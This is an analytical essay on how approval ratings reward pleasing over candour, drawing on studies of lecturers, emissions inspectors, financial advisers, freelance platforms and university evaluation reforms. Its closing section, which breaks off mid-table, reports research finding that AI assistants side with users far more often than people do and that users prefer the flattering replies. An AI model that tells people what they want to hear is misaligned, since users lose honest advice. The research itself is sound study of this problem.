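Holding the content constant separates manner from substance. In 2013 the psychologist Shana Carpenter and her colleagues published experiments using two videos of the same very short science lecture. In one version the delivery was fluent. In the other, the instructor avoided eye contact, spoke unclearly and kept losing the flow. The researchers measured three things:

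- **Ratings.** Students rated the fluent instructor as better prepared and more effective.
- **Predicted learning.** Students who saw the fluent version thought they had learned more.
- **Tested learning.** The two groups remembered about the same amount.

In a second experiment, the students could study the script afterwards. Overconfidence from the fluent lecture might have led them to study less, but the difference in study time was not significant, so the misjudgment did no measurable harm in this case.

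BPS Research Digest's *Engaging lecturers can breed overconfidence* (2013) points out that a fumbling lecturer may do more damage in real life, where students can let their minds wander or skip class, than in a short video, which gives them little chance to do either. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues therefore used a 22-minute lecture in *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*, again with one instructor delivering it in two ways, and fluency still affected how students judged the instructor. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. *Instructor Fluency Correlates with Students' Ratings of Their Learning and Their Instructor* found the association in an actual course, though the more fluent instructors there may also have taught better.

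These experiments are good evidence that polish raises ratings even when it adds nothing to learning, but they don't show that polish is bad for students. To show that, an experiment would have to find something that makes a class feel worse but helps students learn more.

### Active and passive physics classes

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, found such a case in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the twelfth week, they randomly assigned students to two rooms with different instructors for two classes. In the first class, on static equilibrium, one room had a polished lecture, in which the instructor solved example problems while students listened and took notes. The other had active learning, in which students tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor showed them the solution. In the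 second class, on fluids, the rooms switched methods, so every student experienced both and each instructor used both. Both rooms used the same handouts, slides and solutions.

After each class, students said how far they agreed with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". They then took a 12-question test, written by a researcher who had seen only the list of learning objectives. The results for the 149 students went in opposite directions:

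| Active class compared with lecture | Difference | Where the median lecture student would rank |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of having learned | 0.56 standard deviations lower | would fall to about the 29th percentile |
| Test score | 0.46 standard deviations higher | would rise to about the 68th percentile |

Students also rated the teaching in the lectures more highly and were more inclined to want all their physics classes taught that way. Deslauriers told Inside Higher Ed that students liked the active classes and felt they learned from them, but felt more positive about the polished lecture.

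The random assignment and the swap make this the strongest evidence so far that students can feel they have learned more when they have learned less. But the students took each test straight after class, so we don't know how much of the advantage lasted. The lecturers also tried to be as fluent as possible, and an ordinary lecture might have misled students less. Finally, the experiment covered only two class meetings, and students might come to see the value of active learning over a whole semester.

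Other studies suggest that the gap is common but not universal. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5 percent of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 percent in courses with little. Those students weren't randomly assigned, so the courses may have differed in other ways. Allen and Baughman (2016) did randomize tutorial groups in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*. The 39 students in their statistics workshops knew more after an activity-based version but didn't rate it higher. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomized trial that made the same kind of comparison, medical students felt they learned more in the active class. They had already finished a degree and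 a year of medical school, which may have made them better judges of their own learning.

### What happened when students heard about the gap

Deslauriers and colleagues also tried telling students that a smooth lecture can create a false feeling of learning. Near the start of a physics course that used active learning, the instructor gave a 20-minute talk on this effect and the evidence for active learning. At the end of the semester, over 65 percent of students reported that their feelings about the effectiveness of active learning had improved significantly, and 75 percent said the talk had helped them feel more favorable toward the method.

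This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers don't describe a comparison group that took the course without the talk, and they acknowledge that students can discover the value of active learning on their own during a semester. Students may also have told the instructor what he hoped to hear. The survey doesn't show whether the talk made anyone learn more or rate the teaching higher. In separate interviews, 17 students from the original experiment saw its results, and 14 said this would change how they studied, but this is again only a stated intention.

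### Why ease earns higher ratings

Clients can only rate what they perceive, and ease is usually easier to perceive than benefit. A student knows at once whether a lecture was hard to follow. To know how much she learned, she'd have to test herself, and a beginner may not know enough to recognize her own mistakes. So she uses ease as a clue. As a rough sketch, treat her feeling of having learned as a weighted average:

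feeling of learning = w × actual learning + (1 − w) × ease

Here w is how well she can judge her own learning, from 0 to 1. In the physics experiment, actual learning was 0.46 standard deviations higher in the active class. Suppose the class also felt one standard deviation less easy. With w = 0.3, the feeling of learning would be 0.3 × 0.46 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.56, the gap the researchers found. With w = 0.8, it would be +0.17, and the student would correctly prefer the active class. Nobody has measured these weights, and this is only an illustration that fits the result. But two findings suggest that w rises with expertise. The medical students preferred the active class, and in the Harvard data, students who knew more physics beforehand had feelings of learning that matched their test results better.

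It is often sensible for students to judge how much they are learning by how easy a lecture feels, since a clear explanation usually teaches more than a muddled one. That judgment goes wrong when teachers can make a lecture feel easier without teaching more, and get higher ratings for doing so.

Students might also mark down hard classes simply because they dislike the work, as Braga and colleagues assume in their Bocconi model. Telling students that effort is a sign of learning could correct a misjudgment, but it wouldn't make the effort more pleasant. The Harvard interviews fit both explanations. Of the 17 students, 14 described frustration and confusion in the active classes, and all but one found the lecture more enjoyable.

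The man with the cough has the same difficulty. He can tell whether the doctor was warm and confident, but not whether she was right about the virus. A doctor who admits she isn't certain may come across a little like the halting lecturer, and people comparing an AI assistant's answers may be no more able than the patient to check them. But none of these experiments involved doctors, and patients may value an honest "I think" more than students value a stumbling lecture.

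Some evidence suggests that teachers respond to these reactions, as link 3 requires. Deslauriers and colleagues cite research in which a third of instructors who tried active teaching went back to lecturing, many of them because students complained. Instructors also give worries about their evaluations, along with lack of time and resources, as reasons for not trying it. These are teachers' own explanations, and students can complain to a teacher without any survey.

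## Inspectors, advisers and platform sellers: audits and field data from commerce

Customers can put pressure on a business without a survey, because they can go elsewhere. This causes trouble when they are paying for a judgment that is supposed to be independent. In an emissions test, the driver wants the car to pass and the state wants an accurate result, but the driver chooses the garage.

### Passing cars that should fail

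New York licenses private businesses, mostly repair shops, to test cars' emissions, and it fixes the price of the test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests that 11,423 stations carried out between 2007 and 2010, when the price was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Since the stations couldn't compete on price, they had to compete on service, and drivers mostly want their cars to pass. About 93 percent of the cars did.

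In these tests, the inspector reads the car's onboard computer, and the car fails if the computer has turned on a warning light and stored a fault. A dishonest mechanic can erase the fault by disconnecting the battery, but that also resets several "readiness indicators", which are set again only after the car has driven a fair distance. A car with too many unset indicators also fails. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 can pass with two unset indicators and later cars with only one, so the older cars are easier to pass dishonestly.

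The researchers inferred leniency from pass rates rather than by observing mechanics, and they adjusted for each car's mileage, age, make and model, and for the area and year of the test. A station's pass rate was 0.089 percentage points higher for each additional station within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. The first rival seemed to have about three times that effect. Only 7 percent of cars fail, so a rise of 0.089 points means that, for each extra rival, roughly one in 80 cars that would otherwise fail passes.

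Cars in crowded areas might simply be in better condition, in ways the data don't record. The researchers therefore checked whether the pattern was stronger where cheating would be easier or more profitable.

| Tests compared | Rise in pass rate per nearby rival, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cars from 2000 or earlier | 0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | about 0 |
| Stations in their first year | 0.29 |
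| Established stations | 0.07 |
| Ordinary cars | 0.11 |
| Luxury cars, whose owners switch stations less | about 0 |

Together these results are hard to explain without some cheating. The comparison by model year is a little weaker than it looks, because it sets all the older cars against all the newer ones. Newer cars seldom fail, so even a very lenient station has few that it could wrongly pass. Comparing only 2000 and 2001 models would have been a better test.

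Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 stations that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities. These stations have no customers to lose, and their pass rates fell by about 0.8 points per neighbor, roughly nine times the size of the rise at ordinary stations. Competition can't explain the fall, so fleets in dense areas must differ in some other way, which makes them a poor comparison group. The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove competition caused the leniency at ordinary stations.

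Drivers punished stations for failing their cars. The owner of a car that failed was 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year, and stations with more rivals were more likely to lose these customers. Stations want them back for the repair work. The researchers cite an estimate of over $2,200 a year for servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, about half of it gross profit.

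They argue that losing this business costs a station far more than it gains by repairing the cars it fails, but this isn't clear from their own figures. About 42 percent of cars return to the same station the next year. If a failed test lowers this to 37 percent, and drivers get repairs where they get inspections, the station loses about $50 a year in expected profit. A $450 repair on a failed car would earn it over $200, although the driver may take that job elsewhere. Stations may have only a weak incentive to cheat, which would fit the small effect on pass rates.

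Inspectors have little to gain, since nearly all of them earn an hourly wage. Earlier research found that when inspectors change jobs, their pass rates move toward those of the new station. Customer pressure therefore seems to reach inspectors through the business, much as pressure on doctors may come through hospital policy.

The researchers estimate that about 39,000 more cars would have failed over the four years if no station had had a rival within 0.2 miles. That is about 2 percent of all failures. They calculate that the extra pollution could equal that of a million additional cars, assuming every wrongly passed car is among the worst polluters on the road. But onboard computers can catch faults before they become severe, so many of these cars probably polluted much less.

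Emissions testing also changes link 4 of the critics' chain, the claim that clients end up worse off. A dishonest pass saves the driver money but leaves the people who breathe the exhaust worse off, and a survey of the station's customers would not reach them.

### Financial advice

A driver knows whether he got what he wanted from the inspection. Someone who hires a financial adviser usually can't tell whether the advice was good, at least for some years. For Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, trained auditors met with advisers and presented different portfolios, each reflecting a different belief about investing:

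- **Chasing returns.** The client moves money into whatever has done well lately. This is usually a mistake, but advisers can earn money by going along with it.
- **Holding company stock.** Too much of the client's savings depends on one firm. Advisers gain little by leaving the money there.
- **Holding very low-fee index funds.** These funds track a whole market cheaply. The client is doing well, but there is little in it for the adviser.

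On the whole, the advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes, and they often reinforced those that earned the advisers money. They encouraged clients to chase returns. They pushed actively managed funds, which charge more because a manager picks the investments, even when the client already had a well-diversified portfolio with low fees.

This result complicates the critics' argument about pleasing clients. Advisers who only wanted to please would have praised the index funds too, but they argued against them, even though the client holding them wasn't making a mistake. They did agree with a client who was making one. Their advice suited their own income in both cases, so an adviser who contradicts a client isn't necessarily being candid.

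Bad advice of this kind can be expensive. A client who invests $100,000 at a 6 percent annual return would have about $321,000 after 20 years. If she paid an extra percentage point each year for active management, she would have about $265,000. She may stay happy with her adviser throughout, because she never sees how much she would have had without the extra fee.

The audit is good evidence of what advisers recommend, since the auditors brought in portfolios that the researchers had designed. It is weaker evidence of why they recommend it, because some advisers may sincerely believe that active managers are worth the money. The auditors were also strangers to the advisers. An adviser may be franker with a client of ten years, or may have more to lose by being frank.

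### How freelancers' ratings reached the maximum

Sellers on online marketplaces face public ratings as well as the threat of losing customers. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large website where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming and design, then rate them from one to five stars. The share of jobs that earned five stars rose from 33 percent at the start of the data to 85 percent at the end. The average rating rose from 3.74 in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. Ratings also rose on four other platforms, including a rival labor market and a home-rental site.

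Freelancers might have improved, or employers might have lowered their standards. To separate these explanations, the researchers looked for other evidence of how satisfied the employers were.

The best evidence comes from employers' private answers. In 2013 a freelancing website began asking them whether they would hire the freelancer again, and promised not to show the answer to the freelancer or to other employers. About 15 percent answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4 percent gave a public rating of three stars or lower. Of those who privately said "definitely not", 28 percent publicly gave four stars or more. Hardly any employers did the reverse, answering favorably in private and giving a low rating in public. The website later collected private scores from 0 to 10, which fell over several months while public ratings for the same jobs rose slightly.

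For the longer period, the researchers trained a program on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the written comments, then applied it to later reviews. Actual ratings rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the predicted ratings reached only 4.25. On this estimate, lower standards account for (4.86 − 4.25) / (4.86 − 3.96), or about 68 percent, of the increase. Training the program on a later and larger set of reviews gave 57 percent. The researchers also matched 7,300 pairs of identical sentences from 2008 and 2015. The same sentence came with 0.11 more stars in 2015, about half of the rise between those years.

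Filippas and colleagues treat these figures as minimums, because employers' comments may have become more generous too. But the figures could also be too high, because comments are only a rough guide to satisfaction. If freelancers improved, some happier employers would give more stars but still write "good job", and the researchers would count that as a lower standard. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, put the share due to lower standards at 35 to 45 percent or more. "Roughly half" is probably as precise as the evidence allows.

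### Why a low rating becomes harder to give

The researchers explain the drift with a model in which ratings are either good or bad. An employer who receives bad work hides it behind a good rating if

b ≤ c × Δw

Here b is the value the employer places on telling the truth, Δw is the pay the freelancer would lose because of a bad rating, and c is the share of that loss the employer bears herself. She can bear it as guilt, an angry message, or the freelancer's refusal to work for her again.

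Suppose half of all freelancers do a job well 90 percent of the time and the other half do so 50 percent of the time. A job is worth $100 if done well and nothing if done badly. The next employer sees only the latest rating and pays the average value of work from freelancers with that rating.

| | If all employers are honest | If all employers hide bad work |
|---|---|---|
| Pay after a good rating | $76 | $70 |
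| Pay after a bad rating | $57 | $57 |
| What a bad rating costs the freelancer | $19 | $13 |
| The employer's share, if c is one-fifth | $3.81 | $2.67 |

An employer who values honesty at $2 will hide bad work in either case. Once all employers do, every freelancer has a good rating and earns $70, the market average, so ratings no longer help anyone choose. No single employer has a reason to return to honesty.

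On a five-star scale, low ratings can also become more damaging over time, which a model with only two ratings leaves out. When many freelancers get fours, a four does little harm. As employers start giving fives for ordinary work, a four begins to look like a complaint and hurts the freelancer more. Kind employers then avoid giving fours, which makes them rarer and more damaging still. Ratings of products and restaurants are more spread out, possibly because customers feel less responsible for a particular person's living.

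The website unintentionally tested this explanation in March 2015, when it announced that it would use the private scores to calculate a public average for each freelancer. It updated the average only after five new scores, so that freelancers couldn't tell who had given which. The private scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments changed little. The researchers calculate that at that rate the average would reach the maximum in about seven years. Anonymity protected employers from retaliation, but they still knew that a low score would hurt someone, which suggests that sympathy is a large part of the problem. Some employers may still have worried that the freelancer would guess who had given a low score. In a survey by the website, 20 percent of employers said they had felt pressure to leave a better public rating.

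### Telling customers what four stars means

Workers sometimes tell customers what a low rating means for them. Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars* describes a Lyft driver in California who posted a ratings guide in his car. Next to four stars he had written, "This driver sucks, fire him slowly", and added that four did not mean average or above average.

This is one driver's joke, so it can't show how common coaching is, but it illustrates how coaching can raise a score without improving the service. The Florida hospital that taught its doctors to sit down and explain tests was trying to change what patients experienced, while the driver changed only what his passengers thought the rating meant. He may have been right about its meaning, and a passenger who had meant four stars as praise would want to know. Uber said it would require riders who gave fewer than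 five stars to explain why. That might produce some useful complaints, but it also makes giving a low rating more trouble.

### Lost customers and uninformative ratings

The inspection stations had an incentive to please customers even though the study involved no ratings. Abolishing surveys would not remove that kind of incentive, just as it wouldn't stop patients from looking for a doctor who prescribes opioids more freely. Bennett and colleagues suggest that regulators watch stations more closely in areas with many competitors, or even accept fewer stations and less competition.

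On the freelance website, the customers held back the truth. Their kindness makes the ratings less useful to the next employer and puts more pressure on the freelancers. When most ratings are at the maximum, as in many top-box scores, one mildly disappointed client stands out. Nearly 30 percent of jobs earned three stars or lower early in the website's history, compared with about 4 percent between 2014 and 2016. A programmer who tells a client that his app idea won't work now risks losing the job and getting a rating that will make her look like one of the worst freelancers on the site.

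## Universities that limited the weight of student evaluations

In 2018 and 2019, Ryerson University in Toronto, the University of Southern California (USC) and the University of Oregon gave student ratings less weight in tenure and promotion decisions. In May 2026, Harvard's faculty voted to limit A grades, which restricts what teachers can offer in return for good ratings. Both measures can reduce the pressure on teachers to please students.

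### The Ryerson arbitration

Ryerson University, now Toronto Metropolitan University, used results from its student Faculty Course Survey in tenure and promotion cases. The faculty association had fought this in contract talks since 2003 and filed grievances in 2009 and 2015, according to *The end of student questionnaires?*, an article from the Canadian Association of University Teachers. A joint committee, a pilot project and mediation failed to end the dispute. In April 2018 the two sides argued it before an arbitrator, William Kaplan, who issued his award that June. He was setting contract terms the two sides couldn't agree on, so the award binds only Ryerson.

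The university argued that the survey gave relevant information despite its problems. It said that low scores could not decide a case but were warning signs that a committee should look into.

The faculty association relied on two experts from the University of California, Berkeley. Richard Freishtat, who directed the campus teaching center, reviewed research in which women, racial minorities and non-native English speakers got lower ratings. Philip Stark, a statistician, argued that averaging ratings makes no more sense than averaging postal codes, because numbers such as 4 for "agree" and 5 for "strongly agree" are only labels (AUNBT's *Student Opinion Surveys* (2019), a summary for faculty in New Brunswick).

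Stark's comparison goes a bit far, since "strongly agree" is at least more favorable than "agree", and no postal code is better than another. But averages hide things that a committee should know. Suppose a lecturer fails three of her 20 students, and all three give her a 1. Eight of the others give her a 5 and nine a 4, for an average of 3.95. A colleague who gets a 4 from 19 students and a 3 from one has the same average. If the committee sees the full distribution, it can ask what happened with those three students.

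Kaplan accepted the experts' evidence and called student evaluations "imperfect at best and downright biased and unreliable at worst" for judging teaching effectiveness. Toronto Metropolitan University's notice to its staff, *Arbitration award concerning Faculty Course Survey* (2018), describes the ruling's practical effects.

| Use of the survey in tenure and promotion cases | Allowed after the award? |
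|---|---|
| As evidence of how effectively someone teaches | No |
| Averages, or comparisons with the department's average | No |
| The question "Overall the faculty member was effective" | No, and the university dropped it from the survey |
| The distribution of answers, as information about students' experience | Yes, if the committee understands the survey's limits |
| Online surveys of classroom courses taught by people without tenure | No, until both sides agree on a substitute |

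Kaplan also told the university to replace the numbers on the rating scale with letters and to train committee members about bias. Committees would judge teaching effectiveness from colleagues' assessments and a teaching dossier, a file of course materials, reflections and other evidence that the teacher compiles.

People disagreed over how much Kaplan had barred. In FAUW's *Feedback on Feedback Questionnaires’ Use and Misuse* (2018), a debate on the blog of the University of Waterloo's faculty association, one participant argued that he had ruled out only the averages, and the other read the award as much stricter. Ryerson's notice falls in between. Committees may still use the survey to learn whether a teacher was available, gave timely feedback, covered the syllabus and treated students fairly. Like AHRQ's patient experience questions, these questions cover events that respondents can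 report accurately, and asking them preserves some of the warning function that Ryerson had argued for.

However, the notice lets committees consider how students felt about their learning, how easy or hard the class was, and whether the assignments improved their understanding. These questions come close to asking whether the teaching was effective. In the Harvard physics experiment, students felt they had learned less in the class where they learned more, and the Ryerson rules still allow a feeling like that into a tenure file as "experience".

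The award is also weaker evidence about student evaluations than people often assume. AUNBT notes that the expert evidence was largely uncontested, so Kaplan didn't have to weigh it against a strong case for the other side. Jim Clark, a reader of Farr's *Arbitration decision on student evaluations of teaching applauded by faculty* (2018), complained that the decision ignored decades of mostly favorable research. Much of that research has since held up badly, but the newer studies suggest that ratings are weakly related to learning, not that they are useless.

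### Why bias carried more weight than candor

Kaplan listed expected grades among the things that skew ratings. *Should student evaluations be used in tenure and promotion?* (2018), a summary by the labor law firm Goldblatt Partners, reports that the evidence indicated expected grades and the teacher's perceived attractiveness had the most direct influence. Even so, the public argument was mostly about gender and race.

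One reason may be that bias gives teachers a legal claim. According to AUNBT's summary of a February 2019 report, a working group of Ontario's faculty federation argued that using the scores to decide pay and employment violates the equal treatment standard in the province's human rights code. The disadvantages of a large class or a bad time slot may balance out over a career as teaching assignments change, but bias against women or racial minorities does not. A teacher whose ratings drop because she set a hard exam has no comparable legal claim.

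The working group raised that problem too, warning that the scores can discourage teachers from trying new methods or taking on difficult subjects, because students may resist them even when they learn more.

Western University, also in Ontario, went further than Ryerson in some respects. Its November 2018 faculty contract stopped the university from using questionnaires to judge teaching in annual reviews and hiring, as well as in promotion and tenure.

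### Southern California and Oregon

In 2018, after reading the research on bias, USC's provost, Michael Quick, barred departments from using student evaluations as a primary measure in promotion and tenure cases, according to *Colleges Are Getting Smarter About Student Evaluations. Here's How* (Doerer, 2019). After faculty input, the university settled on a system based mostly on peer review, in which student ratings count only toward measuring how engaged students were.

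A question-and-answer document in Bar-Cohen's *Teaching Evaluations Update* (2018) lists four possible parts of the peer review: a written reflection by the teacher, a review of the syllabus, a review of exams and grading, and classroom observation. Each school at USC chooses its own mix. The review of exams and grading is most likely to help a candid teacher, because colleagues can see whether her standards are reasonable, while students mostly see how the grade affects them.

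USC also rewrote its questionnaire, replacing vague items with specific ones, such as whether the teacher explained the course objectives and whether the assignments reflected the material covered.

Oregon's reform grew partly out of a concern about candor. In 2016–17, faculty senators pointed out that students might give lower scores to teachers who uphold academic integrity standards (SERC (2025), an account from a science education center at Carleton College). For example, a lecturer who reports two students for copying will probably get lower ratings from both. The senators' discussion then widened to gender and racial bias (SERC (2025)).

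Around the same time, two Oregon students, Emily Wu and Kenneth Ancell, studied the university's own records with the economist Bill Harbaugh. Doerer reports that they found students who took a prerequisite course with a highly rated professor tended to do worse in the next course, other things being equal. Female professors got lower ratings even though their students achieved more. The first result resembles those from the Air Force Academy and Bocconi, but it is weaker evidence because Oregon's students presumably chose their own classes.

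In fall 2019 the University of Oregon replaced its course evaluations with Student Experience Surveys. Students pick from a list the teaching practices that helped them most and those that need work, then explain their choices in writing. The surveys produce no numerical ratings to compare with a department's average, according to the university's *About the Student Experience Survey*. Reviewers also consider colleagues' assessments and the teacher's reflections.

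There is also a midterm survey that only the teacher sees. During a trial, Chuck Kalnbach's management students complained that he hadn't told them enough about what would be on the exam. He had deliberately withheld a study guide so they would learn to handle ambiguity. He explained this to the class and decided to warn the next group at the start of the course. He could respond without giving in, and nobody deciding on his pay or promotion would see the complaint. But he told Doerer that he had stopped looking at his numerical scores 12 years earlier, so he may not have needed this protection.

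Written answers don't necessarily remove bias. CAUT describes a study by Kristina Mitchell and Jonathan Martin in which students in identical online politics courses rated the male instructor higher than the female one. The researchers also found signs of gender bias in the written comments, where students tended to treat women as less experienced and less educated.

The accounts of the changes at Ryerson, USC and Oregon don't report what happened to grades, candor or learning afterwards. Oregon could repeat Wu and Ancell's comparison for courses taken after 2019, although the pandemic disrupted teaching within months of the change. USC let its schools adopt peer review in stages, so researchers could compare early adopters with late ones. So far, the reforms show that a university can weaken the connection between ratings and careers (link 2 of the critics' chain), but not that its teachers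 then become more candid.

### Is peer review better?

The USC provost's office acknowledged in 2018 that the evidence for peer review was at an early stage. Clark was blunter and asked for any proof that colleagues' assessments or dossiers that teachers compile themselves are more valid than student ratings. He noted that students attend for a whole term, while colleagues visit only a few classes.

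Another reader of Farr's article, the former department chair Keith Kinder, had seen senior colleagues observe classes with no idea what to look for. Some judged younger teachers by how similar their teaching was to their own. A teacher judged this way would have a reason to please her colleagues instead of her students.

Colleagues may also hold back criticism when they review each other's teaching. On the freelance website, employers gave good ratings for bad work partly because a low rating would hurt the freelancer and might bring an angry reply. Two professors in the same department may work together for 20 years and review each other every other year, so they have more to lose from a frank assessment than those employers did. To limit these problems, USC trained its reviewers and gave them checklists of observable practices. It also recommended two independent reviews for each teacher,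 and some of its schools considered exchanging reviewers with programs or departments at other institutions.

Ken Ryalls, who ran the IDEA Center, a nonprofit that advises colleges on evaluation, told Doerer that it would be better to fix student evaluations than to drop them. He argued that every human judgment has some bias and that specific questions can reduce it. His defense is reasonable, and USC and Ryerson both partly took this approach by dropping vague questions and keeping some student ratings.

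In September 2019 the American Sociological Association took a similar position. According to the Society of Architectural Historians' *SAH Signs ASA Statement on Student Evaluations of Teaching* (2019), the association called the use of student evaluations in personnel decisions problematic because they are biased and only weakly related to learning, and 17 other scholarly associations endorsed its statement. The statement recommends treating student feedback as one part of a broader assessment. The association can't require universities to do this, and the statement itself didn't replace any university's scores.

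Change has been slow. In June 2026 the faculty senate of California Polytechnic State University was still questioning a survey item that asks whether "Overall, this instructor was educationally effective" (*Resolution on Student Perceptions of Learning Experience*, 2026), nearly the same question that Kaplan had ordered removed from Ryerson's survey eight years earlier. Ohio has moved the other way with Senate Bill 1, a 2025 higher-education law that requires public universities to use student evaluations when they review faculty.

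### Harvard's limit on A's

Harvard's reform limits grades and does not change student evaluations. In 2025 about 60 percent of undergraduate letter grades were A's, up from 24 percent in 2005, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*. In May 2026 the faculty voted 458 to 201 to cap the number of A's in each course at 20 percent of its students plus four, starting in fall 2027.

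| Students in the course | Most A's allowed | Share of the class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 50 | 14 | 28% |
| 150 | 34 | 23% |

The extra four A's are meant to encourage students to take small, challenging seminars. Harvard expects the limit to reduce A's to about a third of letter grades, according to Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*. Teachers can opt out by grading a course only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. In a separate vote of 498 to 157, the faculty decided to award honors by students' average percentile rank instead of their grade-point average, so choosing courses with generous grades should no longer help students earn honors.

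During the debate, some professors said at faculty meetings that realistic grades lead to negative evaluations, which can hurt a tenure case (Harvard Magazine's *At Harvard This Spring, the Watchword Was Action*). These were scattered remarks, but in a 2016 survey by the American Association of University Professors, which Doerer cites, 67 percent of faculty members said that student evaluations push grades up.

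The committee that drafted the limit called grade inflation a collective action problem, meaning that everyone would like to solve it but anyone who tries alone ends up worse off. If a professor without tenure gives A's to a third of her class while her colleagues give them to 60 percent, students who want A's will avoid her course. Those who stay may rate her lower, and employers reading their transcripts can't tell that her A-minus is worth another professor's A. She has put her own students at a disadvantage and risked her job, while barely changing what a Harvard grade means.

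A teacher who cuts back on high grades loses much less if all her colleagues do so at the same time, because students have no easier class to compare hers with. Even if students become harsher raters, scores fall across the university, and a tenure committee comparing her with her colleagues would see little difference. Clients rating freelancers also had little reason to change alone, since no single client gained by returning to honest ratings. In Kotchen and Love's model, a teacher whose average grade is fixed can improve her ratings only by teaching better.

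Harvard's limit is looser than the one in the model because it doesn't restrict A-minuses. If a third of students got A's (4.0) and everyone else got an A-minus (3.67), the average would be 3.78. The median graduate's average is 3.83. A professor could comply with the limit without ever telling a weak student that his work was weak. The limit also doesn't stop professors from making a course pleasant in other ways, such as assigning less reading or giving a polished lecture when a harder exercise would teach more.

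Most of the critics agree that there is a problem. Richard Thomas, a classics professor, told Harvard Magazine that a fixed limit would breed "cut-throat competition" in small classes that ought to be collaborative. A student near the cutoff could lose her own A by helping a classmate. The four extra A's reduce this risk in a class of ten, but a class of 20 can have only eight A's. Stephanie Burt, an English professor who voted for the limit, also thought it would discourage collaboration in courses that rely on group work. In a student association survey, 85 percent of respondents rejected the limit.

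Mohan Rao, a professor of decision sciences at Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, argues in *Harvard’s grade cap won’t restore academic standards* (2026) that the cap treats the symptom. If 12 students in a class of 20 do outstanding work, four of them will get a lower grade than they earned. Rao wants universities to change the incentives instead, by relying less on student evaluations and more on peer review, portfolios and evidence of learning.

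Any fixed limit on A's can be unfair to an unusually strong class. But changing how Harvard judges its teachers wouldn't be enough by itself. Students would still prefer courses with generous grades, and a professor who graded strictly would still put her students at a disadvantage when they applied for jobs. A university could both limit A's and give student ratings less weight.

Harvard will review the limit after three years. If the professors who complained about evaluations are right, the ratings of the university's strictest graders should rise relative to their colleagues' after 2027. Harvard can check this with the evaluations it already collects.

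## Assistants trained on approval: experiments and deployed systems

Approval signals affect an AI assistant directly, through its training, whereas a university can remove student ratings from tenure decisions. Researchers tested whether the critics' chain holds for assistants in 2025 and 2026, and they disagree most about whether training on approval causes sycophancy.

### What users like

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often 11 AI models side with people who ask for advice. On general advice questions, human responses endorsed what the asker had done or planned 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. (The paper says "48%", but its comparisons only make sense as percentage points.) These rates count only answers that clearly took a side, and fewer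 than a third of a typical model's answers did.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster behaved badly. Readers had voted against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dilemma adapted from the forum and read a reply that either sided with them or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant set up to be sycophantic or not. Cheng and colleagues had reported two of the three experiments, with 1,604 participants, in a 2025 preprint. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophantic replies in points on a seven-point scale.

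| Participant's rating | Imagined dilemma, tone varied | Imagined dilemma, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make repairs | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to ask it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

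Because participants were randomly assigned their replies, this is good evidence for link 1. They gave higher ratings to the advice that the forum's voters would have called wrong. Telling them that the reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their trust in it but did not weaken its effect on their judgment. Using a neutral tone instead of a warm one did not weaken the effect either. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants rated the two kinds of assistant as equally objective, so they apparently didn't notice the flattery.

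The main weakness of the experiments is that they had no neutral reply. People tended to read neutral answers as approval, so the experiments compared replies that backed the user with replies that disapproved. Some of the gap in ratings may therefore come from users' dislike of being rebuked, and an assistant that gently raised the other person's side might have been rated higher than the disapproving one.

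The evidence on harm is also less direct than the evidence on liking. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had received the critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received the sycophantic one. But these letters and stated intentions were collected right after one exchange, and the researchers did not check whether the relationships suffered. In the live chats, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for.

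The preference for the sycophantic assistant was moderate. In the live chats, its average quality rating was 0.46 points higher, and the confidence interval implies that ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. At that spread, a randomly chosen person who talked with the sycophantic assistant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who talked with the other assistant about 59 percent of the time.

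People don't like every form of sycophancy, though. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot on a list of statements. The ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers call excitement (the chatbot seemed enthusiastic), obsequiousness (it flattered excessively and seemed eager to please) and uncritical agreement (it supported the user's view and questioned nothing). They then correlated each group of ratings with participants' other opinions of the chatbot in two samples of about 290 people.

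| Correlation with | Excitement | Obsequiousness | Uncritical agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
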